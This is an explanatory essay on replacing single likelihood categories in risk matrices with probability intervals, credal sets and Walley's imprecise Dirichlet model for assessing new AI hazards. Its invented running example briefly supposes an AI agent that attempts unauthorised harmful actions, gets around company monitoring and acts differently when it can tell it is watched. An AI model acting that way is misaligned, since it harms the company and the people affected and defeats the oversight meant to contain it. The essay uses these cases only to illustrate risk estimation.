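# Probability ranges instead of single likelihood categories for new AI hazards

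## What a single likelihood category leaves out when a hazard is new

A probability range gives the chance of an event as a lower and an upper figure, such as 2 to 10 percent. Analysts use ranges when they have too little evidence to support a single number. Many governments and companies instead place each hazard in one of a few likelihood categories, each covering a fixed probability band such as 5 to 25 percent. This works well enough for house fires, which happen every day and leave records. A hazard that has never occurred has no such records, and the evidence about it may fit several categories equally well. New AI systems bring hazards of this kind, and the people who assess them face an old problem from engineering and statistics, which is how to state a probability without claiming to know more than they do.

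Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards, uses that definition, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), assessors estimate likelihood and severity so that someone can then judge whether the risk is acceptable.

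A probability also needs a clearly stated event, which is easy to get wrong with AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm in a single interaction or harm across the whole population of users. Suppose each conversation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and people hold a million conversations with the system in a year. The chance of harm in any one conversation is negligible, but the chance of at least one harm that year is about 63 percent. People therefore need to agree on the event and the period before they debate ranges.

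### The risk matrix and the UK scale

A risk matrix is a grid that rates a hazard by one likelihood category and one severity category. It lets readers compare dozens of hazards at a glance. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that such grids are used in national risk registers, international safety standards and military assessments. It also notes that some of the people who fill them in have little practice, because they do it rarely and only to comply with a rule.

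The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is a prominent example. It is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its likelihood scale has five categories: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25 percent. Each boundary is five times the one before. Local bodies use the same bands; Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) labels them from "very low" to "very high". According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the percentages cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but the next two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.

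Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, the responsible department first estimated a percentage using data, modelling and expert analysis, then converted it into a score from 1 to 5. Readers cannot tell from a score of 4 whether the percentage came from a century of rainfall data or from the judgment of a few experts. The current register gives "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. Assessors can draw on earlier pandemics for that estimate, but other new hazards have no such precedents.

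The running example from here on is an invented hazard, and its numbers do not come from a real assessment. A company is about to deploy an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using the company's software and accounts. The hazard is that within a year the agent causes serious harm that nobody authorised. This agent has never caused such harm, and the assessors' evidence is compatible with any yearly probability between 0.1 and 16 percent. (A later calculation produces the two ends by multiplying ranges along a chain of events.) The national register would not list the agent as such, because the UK government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method. The example uses the register's scale only for convenience.

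| UK category | Band | Part of the running example in the band, one year | The same over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 0.1–0.2% | none |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | whole band | 0.5–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% | whole band | whole band |
| 4 | 5–25% | 5–16% | whole band |
| 5 | above 25% | none | 25–58% |

The yearly range overlaps four of the five categories. Converting it to the register's five-year period moves it up the scale, but it still overlaps four. If the yearly probability *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, so a yearly range of 0.1 to 16 percent becomes 0.5 to 58 percent.

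The same yearly range can put a hazard in category 1, 3 or 4, depending on which number the assessor takes from it. A cautious assessor takes the top, 16 percent, and enters category 4, while a relaxed one takes the bottom and enters category 1. An assessor who wants the middle could use the ordinary average of the two ends, about 8 percent, which is category 4, or the geometric mean, about 1.3 percent, which is category 3. The geometric mean is a natural choice here because the category boundaries grow by multiplication. These assessors reach different categories from the same evidence without making an arithmetical mistake. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a regulator may use the upper bound to err on the side of caution or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary requirements. Either policy can be defended, but a reader who sees only a mark in a grid cannot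 tell which one the assessor followed.

### Chance, ignorance and disagreement about the model

Analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A die known to be fair has only aleatory uncertainty, and further study won't change its one-in-six chance of rolling a six. A stranger's die has both kinds, because it may be loaded. Rolling it a few hundred times would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. Yet someone asked for a single probability of a six before the first roll might well say "one in six" for either die.

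For the AI agent, the range of 0.1 to 16 percent is wide because the assessors do not know which yearly probability is right, not because the risk changes from year to year. This uncertainty is epistemic, so testing might reduce it, and paying for more evidence makes sense only where the evidence could narrow the range.

Probabilities usually come from counting how often an event happens over many repetitions, but a new hazard has none. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) therefore follows a common recommendation in risk science and uses subjective probabilities, which express an assessor's degree of belief. In its example, an evaluator states a chance between 25 and 50 percent that a model produces inaccurate information, instead of a 40 percent chance, and describes the knowledge behind the figures and how strong it is. The range shows the epistemic uncertainty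 that a single figure would leave out.

Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. This is worse than facing a loaded die. Everyone at the table agrees that the stranger's die has six faces, but people assessing a new AI system may not agree on the list of things that can happen. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace chains of failures and assign each a probability, normally starts from such a list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) names this as the limit on applying the method directly to AI, because the classical version assumes that engineers can broadly identify and specify the ways of failing in advance. Even a range as wide as the agent's may be too narrow if the assessors have left out a whole route to harm.

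### What goes wrong even when the numbers are known

Criticism of risk matrices long predates concern about AI agents, and the main objections apply even when a hazard is well understood. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed the grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. This is partly because very different risks can receive the same rating, which he called range compression. On the UK scale, hazards at 6 percent and 24 percent share a category, though the second is four times as probable. The lowest category has no lower bound, so it includes both one in a thousand and one in a billion.

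Cox also found that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. This can happen even in the smallest possible matrix, a two-by-two. Suppose probability and consequence are each measured from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Hazards that are high on both get the top rating, hazards that are low on both get the bottom rating, and the rest get a middle rating. A hazard with probability 0.65 and consequence 0.10 then gets the middle rating, while one with probability 0.375 and consequence 0.375 gets the bottom rating. But the expected loss, which is probability times consequence, is 0.065 for the first and 0.141 for the second, so the hazard with more than twice the expected loss has the lower rating.

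The matrix makes the same mistake with many other pairs. In both of these hazards, the probability and the consequence add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, the more probable ones are always milder. Those in the bottom cell have probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 and expected losses from 0.125 to 0.141, while those in the mixed cells, which the matrix rates higher, all have expected losses below 0.125. Anyone who uses the matrix to compare a middle-rated hazard with a bottom-rated one from this group will therefore be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox concluded that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Real hazards will rarely follow this pattern so exactly, but more severe hazards are often less frequent, as large fires are rarer than small ones.

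Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a case that Cox drew from a US military standard. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity and a ten-pound spill marginal or critical. The second tank is therefore rated the higher risk, even though it loses 10 pounds a week and the first loses 52.5.

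Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgments built into them. Krisper lists 24 problems with the matrices and would replace them entirely with quantitative ranges and probability distributions. One of the 24 is the neglect of uncertainty, which is the most serious of them for a new hazard. In the calculation above, the assessor knew both numbers exactly and the grid still gave a misleading result. The assessor of the AI agent has to choose among four categories before any of those errors can arise.

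### Is a category not already a range?

A defender of the matrix could fairly reply that it already provides ranges. Category 4 means "5 to 25 percent", which is a lower and an upper probability, so an assessor who enters it has not given a point estimate (a single number).

The most developed version of this reply in AI comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors using its framework trace, step by step, how a system's capabilities, knowledge and access could lead to harms in society. This long procedure ends in a risk matrix. Assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for unprecedented events, broad bands avoid the false precision of point estimates. They liken the bands to established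 interval methods such as probability bounds analysis, which calculates with upper and lower limits.

Levels 1 to 8 of the likelihood scale each cover a tenfold range of probability. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and its examples include rolling a six. Level 1 runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million, and its examples include a dinosaur-killing asteroid in a given year. Level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, which leaves four powers of ten between it and level 1 unassigned. The gap may be deliberate, since the examples for level 0 are things that are provably impossible and perpetual motion machines, but it means that no level fits a global catastrophe that an assessor puts at one in a billion. Rounding up to level 1 gives a risk level of 6, while rounding down to level 0 gives a risk level of 0.

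On this scale the AI agent's range covers likelihood levels 6 and 7 and part of level 8. If the harm were of the third severity level, which begins at 700 deaths or 7 billion dollars of damage, the risk level would be 5, 6 or 7. Unlike a bare matrix, the framework has a stated policy for such cases. Team members first estimate separately, then compare their reasoning where they differ widely, and use the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. If one assessor still chose likelihood level 8, the team would record the agent at risk level 7. They would record the same risk level for a hazard of equal severity whose likelihood had been established as 15 percent from decades of data.

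The defence fails because the designer of a scale fixes the width of each category before anyone has looked at a hazard, while the width of a range should depend on the evidence about that hazard. The number of levels has little to do with it. Suppose good records put the yearly probability of a server fault between 2 and 3 percent. Level 7 widens that to between 1 and 10 percent and discards what the assessors knew. The AI agent's range, by contrast, is too wide for any single category. Its upper figure is 160 times its lower one, while levels 1 to 8 each span a factor of ten and the UK categories with two boundaries span a factor of five. An assessor who enters "5 to 25 percent" for the agent in effect rules out every probability below 5 percent, which the evidence does not justify. Wider categories would not solve this. A band from 0.1 to 25 percent would contain the agent's range, but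 it would also contain many hazards that a matrix is meant to tell apart, and it would worsen Cox's range compression.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off in using moderately broad bands instead of asking assessors to work out their own uncertainty figures, which they say could be gruelling. The reduced workload matters for a team with hundreds of scenarios to assess. The team also loses very little when the real uncertainty is about a factor of ten and falls within one level. The framework also lets assessors enter several combinations of severity and likelihood for one scenario, but these are meant to cover different pathways or contexts, not uncertainty about a single pathway.

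The framework's written records partly make up for what the bands leave out. For every pathway, assessors must record their key assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality and relevance of the evidence, the known uncertainties and possible biases, and how far the result would shift if a critical assumption changed. For the agent, they might write that they chose level 8 on the assumption that it can get around the company's monitoring, and that without this assumption the estimate falls to level 6. A reader can then see roughly how wide the range is and also the reason for it, which would be missing from two percentages alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the framework robust and defensible, a description that fits the record-keeping better than the bands.

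The record does not require a lower and an upper probability, so one team may describe its doubts in numbers and another in adjectives. When the paper appeared, the workbook that holds the log was an alpha version in its first user tests, and nobody could yet say how thoroughly assessors would fill it in. More importantly, the workbook calculates the risk level from the two chosen levels alone, without using the written doubts, and copies the maximum to a summary report card. Wisakanto and colleagues tell readers to consult the card together with the log, but someone who reads only the card will see the same risk level, 7, for the AI agent and for the hazard with decades of data.

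## Probability intervals and credal sets

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability compatible with the assessor's evidence, and the upper probability is the largest. Together they form a probability interval, whose width reflects missing evidence. A single probability is the special case where the two are equal. Probability intervals would distinguish the two hazards that share risk level 7. The lower and upper probabilities are both about 15 percent for the hazard with decades of data, but 0.1 and 16 percent for the AI agent.

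The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of its opposite. So an assessor who gives the agent a 0.1 to 16 percent chance of causing serious harm must, to be consistent, give it an 84 to 99.9 percent chance of causing none.

The lower probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 100 percent, unlike ordinary probabilities. The agent's lower probabilities are 0.1 percent for harm and 84 percent for no harm, which add up to 84.1 percent and leave a gap of 15.9 points, equal to the width of the interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this gap as the degree to which the evidence does not bear on the question. With a single probability, the gap is always zero, even when the assessor knows very little.

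### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field of imprecise probability its name, explained the two figures as prices for a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays £1,000 if the agent causes serious harm within the year, and nothing otherwise. The lower probability corresponds to the highest price at which the assessor would buy the ticket, which is £1. The upper probability corresponds to the lowest price at which they would sell it, which is £160. At any price in between, they would do neither. (Walley assumes that the assessor values every pound equally and neither seeks nor avoids risk.)

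The "one minus" rule follows from these prices. Someone who sells the ticket for £160 gains £160 if there is no harm and loses £840 if there is. Someone who pays £840 for the opposite ticket, which pays £1,000 if there is no harm, gains and loses the same amounts in the same cases. So if an assessor's lowest selling price for the first ticket is £160, their highest buying price for the second must be £840.

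Earlier in the twentieth century, Bruno de Finetti used bets like these to justify ordinary probability. He assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price, so the buying and selling prices are equal and give a single probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on Smith's work. Bookmakers and financial traders normally keep a gap between their buying and selling prices. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that part of the gap is profit, but that there is evidence it also responds to uncertainty about how the asset will perform.

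The prices must still be consistent with one another. An assessor who would pay £200 for the harm ticket and £850 for the no-harm ticket would spend £1,050 to receive exactly £1,000. Walley's conditions rule out such certain losses. A person's buying prices satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set of ordinary probability distributions across which each price is the lowest expected payout of its ticket. Anyone who accepts the conditions is therefore committed to reasoning as if from a set of distributions.

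Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends single probabilities, objects that a person may refuse every bet except an extremely favourable one, so their betting prices may reflect caution rather than belief. In risk assessment, an assessor who fears blame can always write "0 to 100 percent" and never be wrong. A scoring rule can give forecasters the best expected score for stating single probabilities honestly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no numerical score has quite this property for ranges, which makes the problem harder to solve. In response to Williamson's objection, the encyclopedia cites Mark Kaplan's 1983 point that forcing someone to name 0.8 does not give them a reason for 0.8. Kaplan's point is fair, but it does not stop assessors from being overcautious, so someone has to review the reasons for each end of a range.

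### Credal sets and expected loss

A credal set contains all the probability distributions compatible with what the assessor knows. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term. Another philosopher, James Joyce, uses the common metaphor of a committee in which every member has a complete and exact set of probabilities. The assessor has a definite opinion on anything all the members agree about. When they differ, their lowest and highest figures are the lower and upper probabilities.

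Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why the whole set of distributions matters, not just the intervals. The urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The number of blue marbles can be anything from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possible distributions for the next draw. Blue has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and so does yellow. But "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 in all 61 distributions, because the blue and yellow marbles always total 60. Adding the two intervals without using the set would give a range from 0 to 4/3.

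A credal set also gives a range of expected losses. For each distribution in the set, an analyst multiplies the probability of every outcome by its loss and adds up the results. The smallest and largest totals are the ends of the range.

Suppose the agent's harm can take two forms, which never occur in the same year. It might leak customer records, which would cost £1 million, or send payments to the wrong accounts, which would cost £5 million. The assessors know that the combined probability is between 0.1 and 16 percent, and that wrong payments are no more likely than a leak. Since expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, its extremes lie at the corners of the set, and here there are only four to check:

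| Combined probability | How it divides | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | all leak | £1,000 |
| 0.1% | half leak, half wrong payments | £3,000 |
| 16% | all leak | £160,000 |
| 16% | half leak, half wrong payments | £480,000 |

The expected loss is therefore between £1,000 and £480,000. An analyst who kept only the separate intervals, up to 16 percent for a leak and up to 8 percent for wrong payments, would calculate a maximum of £560,000. That figure requires a combined probability of 24 percent, which the assessors have ruled out. Decision rules can start from either range, but the one from the full set is narrower and just as safe.

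### Confidence intervals and distributions over a probability

A probability interval has a different meaning from a confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a sample, by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. If testers run 100 trials and see no failures, the usual one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95 percent, because at that rate 100 trials would still produce no failures one time in twenty. This calculation requires a sample and accounts only for chance variation in it. The agent's range can also rest on expert argument or engineering limits. Its upper end, 16 percent, is the highest probability that fits the evidence, and the range has no confidence level.

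Treating every probability in the range as equally likely and then averaging produces a single number again, and that number depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the range. Spread evenly between 0.1 and 16 percent, the agent's yearly probability averages about 8 percent. But the assessors could equally describe their ignorance in waiting times. If the yearly probability is constant, the average wait for a first harm is between 6.25 years (at 16 percent) and 1,000 years (at 0.1 percent). Spread evenly over those waiting times, the yearly probability averages only about 0.5 percent. Nothing in the evidence favours one description over the other, yet the answers differ by a factor of 16. Bradley gives a real case from climate modelling, where the speed at which ice falls through clouds and the time it stays in them are inversely related, so a modeller cannot treat both as evenly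 spread.

If the assessors had records from forty similar agents, they would have grounds for a particular distribution and should use it. Defenders of single probabilities also point out that such a distribution can show how much evidence there is, since a probability based on hundreds of trials changes far less after one more trial than a probability based on none. They are right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this makes no difference to the choice of someone who simply maximises expected value. That person would pay the same for a bet at a given probability, however much evidence supported it.

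Critics also ask why an assessor who cannot justify one exact number should be able to justify two. In practice the ends of a range are usually rough estimates, and one could give ranges for the ends, then ranges for those. The encyclopedia answers that a model should be only as complicated as the job requires. For example, people need to include the moon's gravity when they calculate tides, but not when they calculate a cannonball's flight.

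### A failure that nobody has observed

The usual evidence about a new hazard is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) turns such a run into a probability interval. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, introduces it with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. The task is to give the probability of drawing red, first before any marbles have been drawn and again after six draws have produced one red.

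With only two outcomes, failure and no failure, the model works as follows.

1. Begin with a set of starting distributions. Each is equivalent to having already seen *s* imaginary trials, of which some share *t* were failures. The number *s* is fixed, but *t* takes every value between 0 and 1.
2. Run *N* real trials and count the failures, *a*.
3. Update each distribution by Bayes' rule, which here just adds the real trials to the imaginary ones. The probability that the next trial fails becomes (*a* + *st*)/(*N* + *s*).
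4. Take the smallest and largest results. These come from *t* close to 0 and *t* close to 1, so the interval runs from *a*/(*N* + *s*) to (*a* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

If nobody has seen a failure, *a* is zero and the interval runs from 0 to *s*/(*N* + *s*). The table compares this interval with Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula that gives a single probability of (*a* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

| Clean trials | Interval with *s* = 1 | Interval with *s* = 2 | Laplace's rule |
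|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.0099 | 0 to 0.0196 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.0001 | 0 to 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Laplace's figure is always the midpoint of the interval with *s* = 2. After 10,000 trials the interval is so narrow that it hardly matters which one an assessor uses, but before any trials it matters a great deal. Laplace's rule gives 0.5 both for an untested system and for one that failed in 50 of 100 trials, while the interval is 0 to 1 for the first and 0.49 to 0.51 for the second.

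Laplace's rule also depends on how finely the assessor divides the outcomes, because it adds one imaginary trial for each. If the agent's assessors count "leak" and "wrong payment" as separate outcomes alongside "no harm", the rule gives a 2/3 chance of harm before any trials. After 100 trials without harm, it gives 0.0194, almost double the 0.0098 it would give if they counted all harms as one outcome, although the evidence is the same. Walley's interval stays the same however they divide the harms, which is valuable when nobody has a complete list of them.

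The lower bound stays at zero as long as no failure occurs, since clean trials cannot prove that failure is possible. If trial 101 fails, the interval with *s* = 2 becomes 0.97 to 2.91 percent. The upper bound after 100 clean trials, 1.96 percent, is the probability that the next trial fails under the most pessimistic distribution in the set. It is lower than the confidence limit of 2.95 percent because that limit applies to the long-run failure rate.

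A bound for one trial can also seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 tasks without harm and will do another 10,000 next year. The upper probability of harm on the next task is 0.02 percent, but Bernard's formula for several future trials gives an upper probability of 75 percent for at least one harm during the year. Lowering that to the 16 percent in the running example would take about 110,000 tasks without harm, or eleven years of work.

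### Which trials count

These bounds assume that the trials and the later use are random samples from one population. A slightly weaker assumption, called exchangeability, is enough. It means that the order of the results carries no information, so the sequence would be equally probable if a test result swapped places with a deployment result. Tests of an AI agent can easily break this assumption, because testers may use invented accounts and short tasks, while the deployed agent handles real money, works for days and meets people trying to misuse it.

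It is safest to count only trials in which the failure could have happened. Suppose the testers ran 10,000 tasks, but only 50 of them let the agent make payments. For the hazard of wrong payments, *N* is then 50, and with *s* = 2 the upper bound on the probability of a wrong payment is 3.8 percent per payment task. With *N* = 10,000, the bound would have been 0.02 percent, almost 200 times lower.

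The interval is widest for a capability that nobody has yet seen. Suppose the current agent cannot get around the company's monitoring, but its next version might. Ten thousand clean trials of the current version give a good estimate of how often that version fails. But none of those trials involved an agent that could evade monitoring, so for the next version *N* is zero and the interval is 0 to 1. Three clean trials of an agent with the new ability would lower the upper bound only to 40 percent. The assessors might argue that experience with the old version counts for something, and they could be right. But the basic model treats each trial as either relevant or irrelevant, so any partial weight they give the old trials is their own judgment, and they should say so. A narrower range has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge about the separate steps that would lead to harm.

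### The choice of *s*

The most obvious objection to Walley's model is that its bounds depend on *s*, which the assessor chooses. After a long run of clean trials, moving from *s* = 1 to *s* = 2 nearly doubles the upper bound. More trials lower the upper bound for both values of *s* but leave the ratio almost unchanged. A company trying to get under a regulator's limit would therefore have a reason to prefer *s* = 1.

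Bernard replies that values of *s* outside a narrow band cause problems. As *s* approaches zero, the assessor learns too fast and treats failure as practically impossible after a single clean trial. As *s* grows without limit, the assessor never learns anything. *s* is also the number of trials it takes to halve the width of the starting interval. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values.

A more technical argument supports setting *s* to at least 1. Suppose a process succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and we want to know whether its true success rate is above one half. Standard significance tests give different p-values depending on whether the experimenter had planned to stop after ten trials, after eight successes or after two failures, and on how the test treats results exactly as extreme as the observed one. The p-values range from 1.1 to 5.5 percent, so they fall on both sides of the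 usual 5 percent cutoff. Walley's model with *s* = 1 gives an interval with exactly those ends, so it covers every version of the test. With *s* = 2 and two outcomes, the set of starting distributions also includes Laplace's.

This defence shows that 1 and 2 are reasonable conventions, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports either value in particular. A regulator could deal with the company's temptation by fixing *s* in advance for everyone. A factor of two is also small compared with the factor of 160 between the ends of the agent's range, and with the error from counting irrelevant trials.

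### Starting sets that never learn

Levi raised a deeper problem in 1980, which philosophers now call belief inertia. An assessor who wants to assume nothing might start with the set of every possible distribution, but an assessor who starts there can never learn anything.

Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if an agent is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a committee member who started at 50 percent moves to 91 percent, one who started at 1 percent moves to 9 percent, and one who started at one in a million moves to about one in 100,000. Every member's probability rises, but the open set has members starting at every value between 0 and 1, so they still cover that whole range afterward. More such results don't narrow the range, because some members always started close enough to 0 to remain near it.

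Walley's model avoids this problem, even though its first interval is also 0 to 1, because no starting estimate in its set carries more weight than *s* imaginary trials. Bradley describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 8 times in 10. With an open starting set, the probability of heads can still be anything between 0 and 1. With *s* = 2, it is between 0.67 and 0.83.

The bound of 0.0196 depends on assuming perfect detection, but an AI agent's monitoring might miss some harms. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) extended the model to include observers who sometimes record the wrong outcome. They proved that if a failure has any chance of being recorded as a clean result, the upper probability of failure stays at 1 after any number of clean trials. This happens because a committee member who starts out almost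 certain that the system always fails can explain every clean trial as a mistake by the observer.

One of their examples suggests that the problem comes from a tiny part of the set of starting distributions. The example has 35 observations, 12 of them in the category of interest, and an error rate of 20 percent. The probability of that category came out near 0.34 for almost every starting distribution. It rose to 1 only for distributions that initially gave the category a probability above 99.999 percent. Excluding those few distributions would restore a useful interval but would also rule out some opinions before any evidence is seen.

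Walley accepted that an assessor who starts from a fully open set does not learn from evidence. He called such sets "rather trivial models" and recommended starting from sets that are nearly but not completely open. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a completely open set is never a legitimate state of belief. Critics reply that avoiding these sets gives up the reason for using credal sets, which many philosophers adopted so that beliefs would reflect only the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats inertia as a problem for the view that beliefs should do so, and Roger White makes the same point. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which an assessor who follows only the evidence cannot learn, and the ways of avoiding this seem to bring in something other than evidence.

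Another proposal changes the updating rule so that it removes from the set any distribution that made the observed results extremely unlikely. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, it would remove a distribution that had made constant failure almost certain. But nobody has yet worked out the details, and the cutoff would be one more choice like *s*. The critics are right that learning requires an assumption that the evidence does not supply. This is a smaller problem for a risk assessor than for a philosopher who wants a theory based only on evidence, as long as the assumption is written down. Using single probabilities requires a stronger assumption anyway, since it means starting from one distribution.

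### Evidence that widens a range

New evidence can also make an interval wider. This is unsurprising when assessors discover that their tests were badly designed, because they should then be less sure. Statisticians also describe a stranger effect called dilation. In the standard examples, the interval widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

White's version uses a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. The friend then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up. You have learned that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true.

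Before the toss, your probability of heads was 0.5. Let *x* be the probability that the claim is true. The claim faces up if it is true and the coin lands heads, with probability *x*/2, or if it is false and the coin lands tails, with probability (1 − *x*)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1/2 for any *x*. The probability of heads, given that the claim faces up, is therefore *x*/2 divided by 1/2, which is *x*. You know nothing about the claim, so *x*, and now your probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial had faced up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − *x*, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

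White thinks this shows that something is wrong with credal sets. Seeing a claim you know nothing about should not change your view of a fair coin. And if you know today that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 tomorrow, whatever you see, it seems you should adopt that range now. Before the toss, someone who prices bets as Walley describes would gladly pay £450 for a ticket that pays £1,000 on heads. Afterwards they would pay nothing for it, whichever side they saw. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only a partial rescue of Good's result for credal sets.

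Joyce and others reply that the observation is relevant. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the claim would, on seeing it face up, become 90 percent sure of heads, while someone who was only 20 percent sure of it would put heads at 20 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, and a committee that contains both should end up divided. Each member also passes White's test about tomorrow's beliefs. The one who is 90 percent sure of the claim expects to put heads at either 90 or 10 percent, with equal chances, which averages to 50. The range for heads is 0 to 1 whether the claim or its denial faces up, but the committee's opinions differ between the two cases in a way the interval does not show. Members who trust the claim favour heads if it faces up and tails if its denial does.

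Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler trace the puzzle to independence, which is more complicated for sets of distributions than for single ones. As Bradley explains their point, it is easy to mistake an unknown relation between two things for no relation. If you assume that the coin and the writing are independent, *x* has to be 0.5 and the dilation disappears, but you are then saying that you know something about the claim. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so giving up credal sets would not necessarily avoid them.

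These replies are convincing about what the evidence supports, but less convincing about the ticket. Bradley considers dilation harmless or even welcome in engineering work. Analysts who do not know whether two parts of a system tend to fail together or at different times want their results to include both possibilities.

Dilation means that an interval's width is not an exact measure of missing evidence. The probability of heads was precise at first because the coin was fair, not because anyone had watched it land thousands of times. Conversely, if two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, an assessor may be left with a wide interval despite having more evidence than before they spoke. A range of 0.1 to 16 percent could likewise come from a hazard that nobody has studied or from two careful teams that disagree, and the company would need to know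 which before deciding what to investigate next.

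## Carrying ranges through a chain of events

The agent's range of 0.1 to 16 percent comes from three steps that must all happen for the agent to cause serious harm. During the year, the agent must attempt an unauthorised harmful action, the action must get past the company's access controls, and staff must fail to contain the damage. Nobody has seen the whole sequence, but the assessors know something about each step. Testers have watched the agent overstep its instructions in small ways, engineers know which accounts it can reach, and the company has records of how quickly staff stopped earlier software faults.

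| Step | Lower probability | Upper probability | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Success | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Failure to contain | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All three, if independent | 0.001 | 0.16 | 160 |

The product rises whenever one of its factors rises, so its range runs from the product of the three lower ends to the product of the three upper ends. The ratios between the top and bottom of each range also multiply, which is why the top of the agent's range is 160 times the bottom. With ten steps, each having a range whose top is three times its bottom, the top of the final range would be about 59,000 times the bottom.

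Splitting a hazard into more steps therefore helps only if the assessors know the parts much better than the whole. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where the bottlenecks are. But each expert may picture a different attack, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen.

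### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the figures is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens would not change the probability of the others. (The second and third figures describe the company's defences, so they apply even in a year with no attempt.) Steps towards the same harm often share a cause. For example, an agent that can tell when staff are monitoring it may be more likely to attempt harm, to get past the controls and to hide the damage.

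Assessors who know nothing about how the steps are related can use the Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the relation is. For three events with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three happen is:

- at most the smallest of the three, because all three can't happen more often than the rarest one does
- at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, or zero if that is negative, because the chance that at least one fails to happen is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing to happen.

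With the agent's ranges, the probability of serious harm is between zero and 40 percent, since the upper bound is the smallest of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The probability would reach 40 percent if the controls were weak only when the agent also attempted harm and staff also failed to contain it. It would be zero if, say, staff contained the damage whenever the controls failed.

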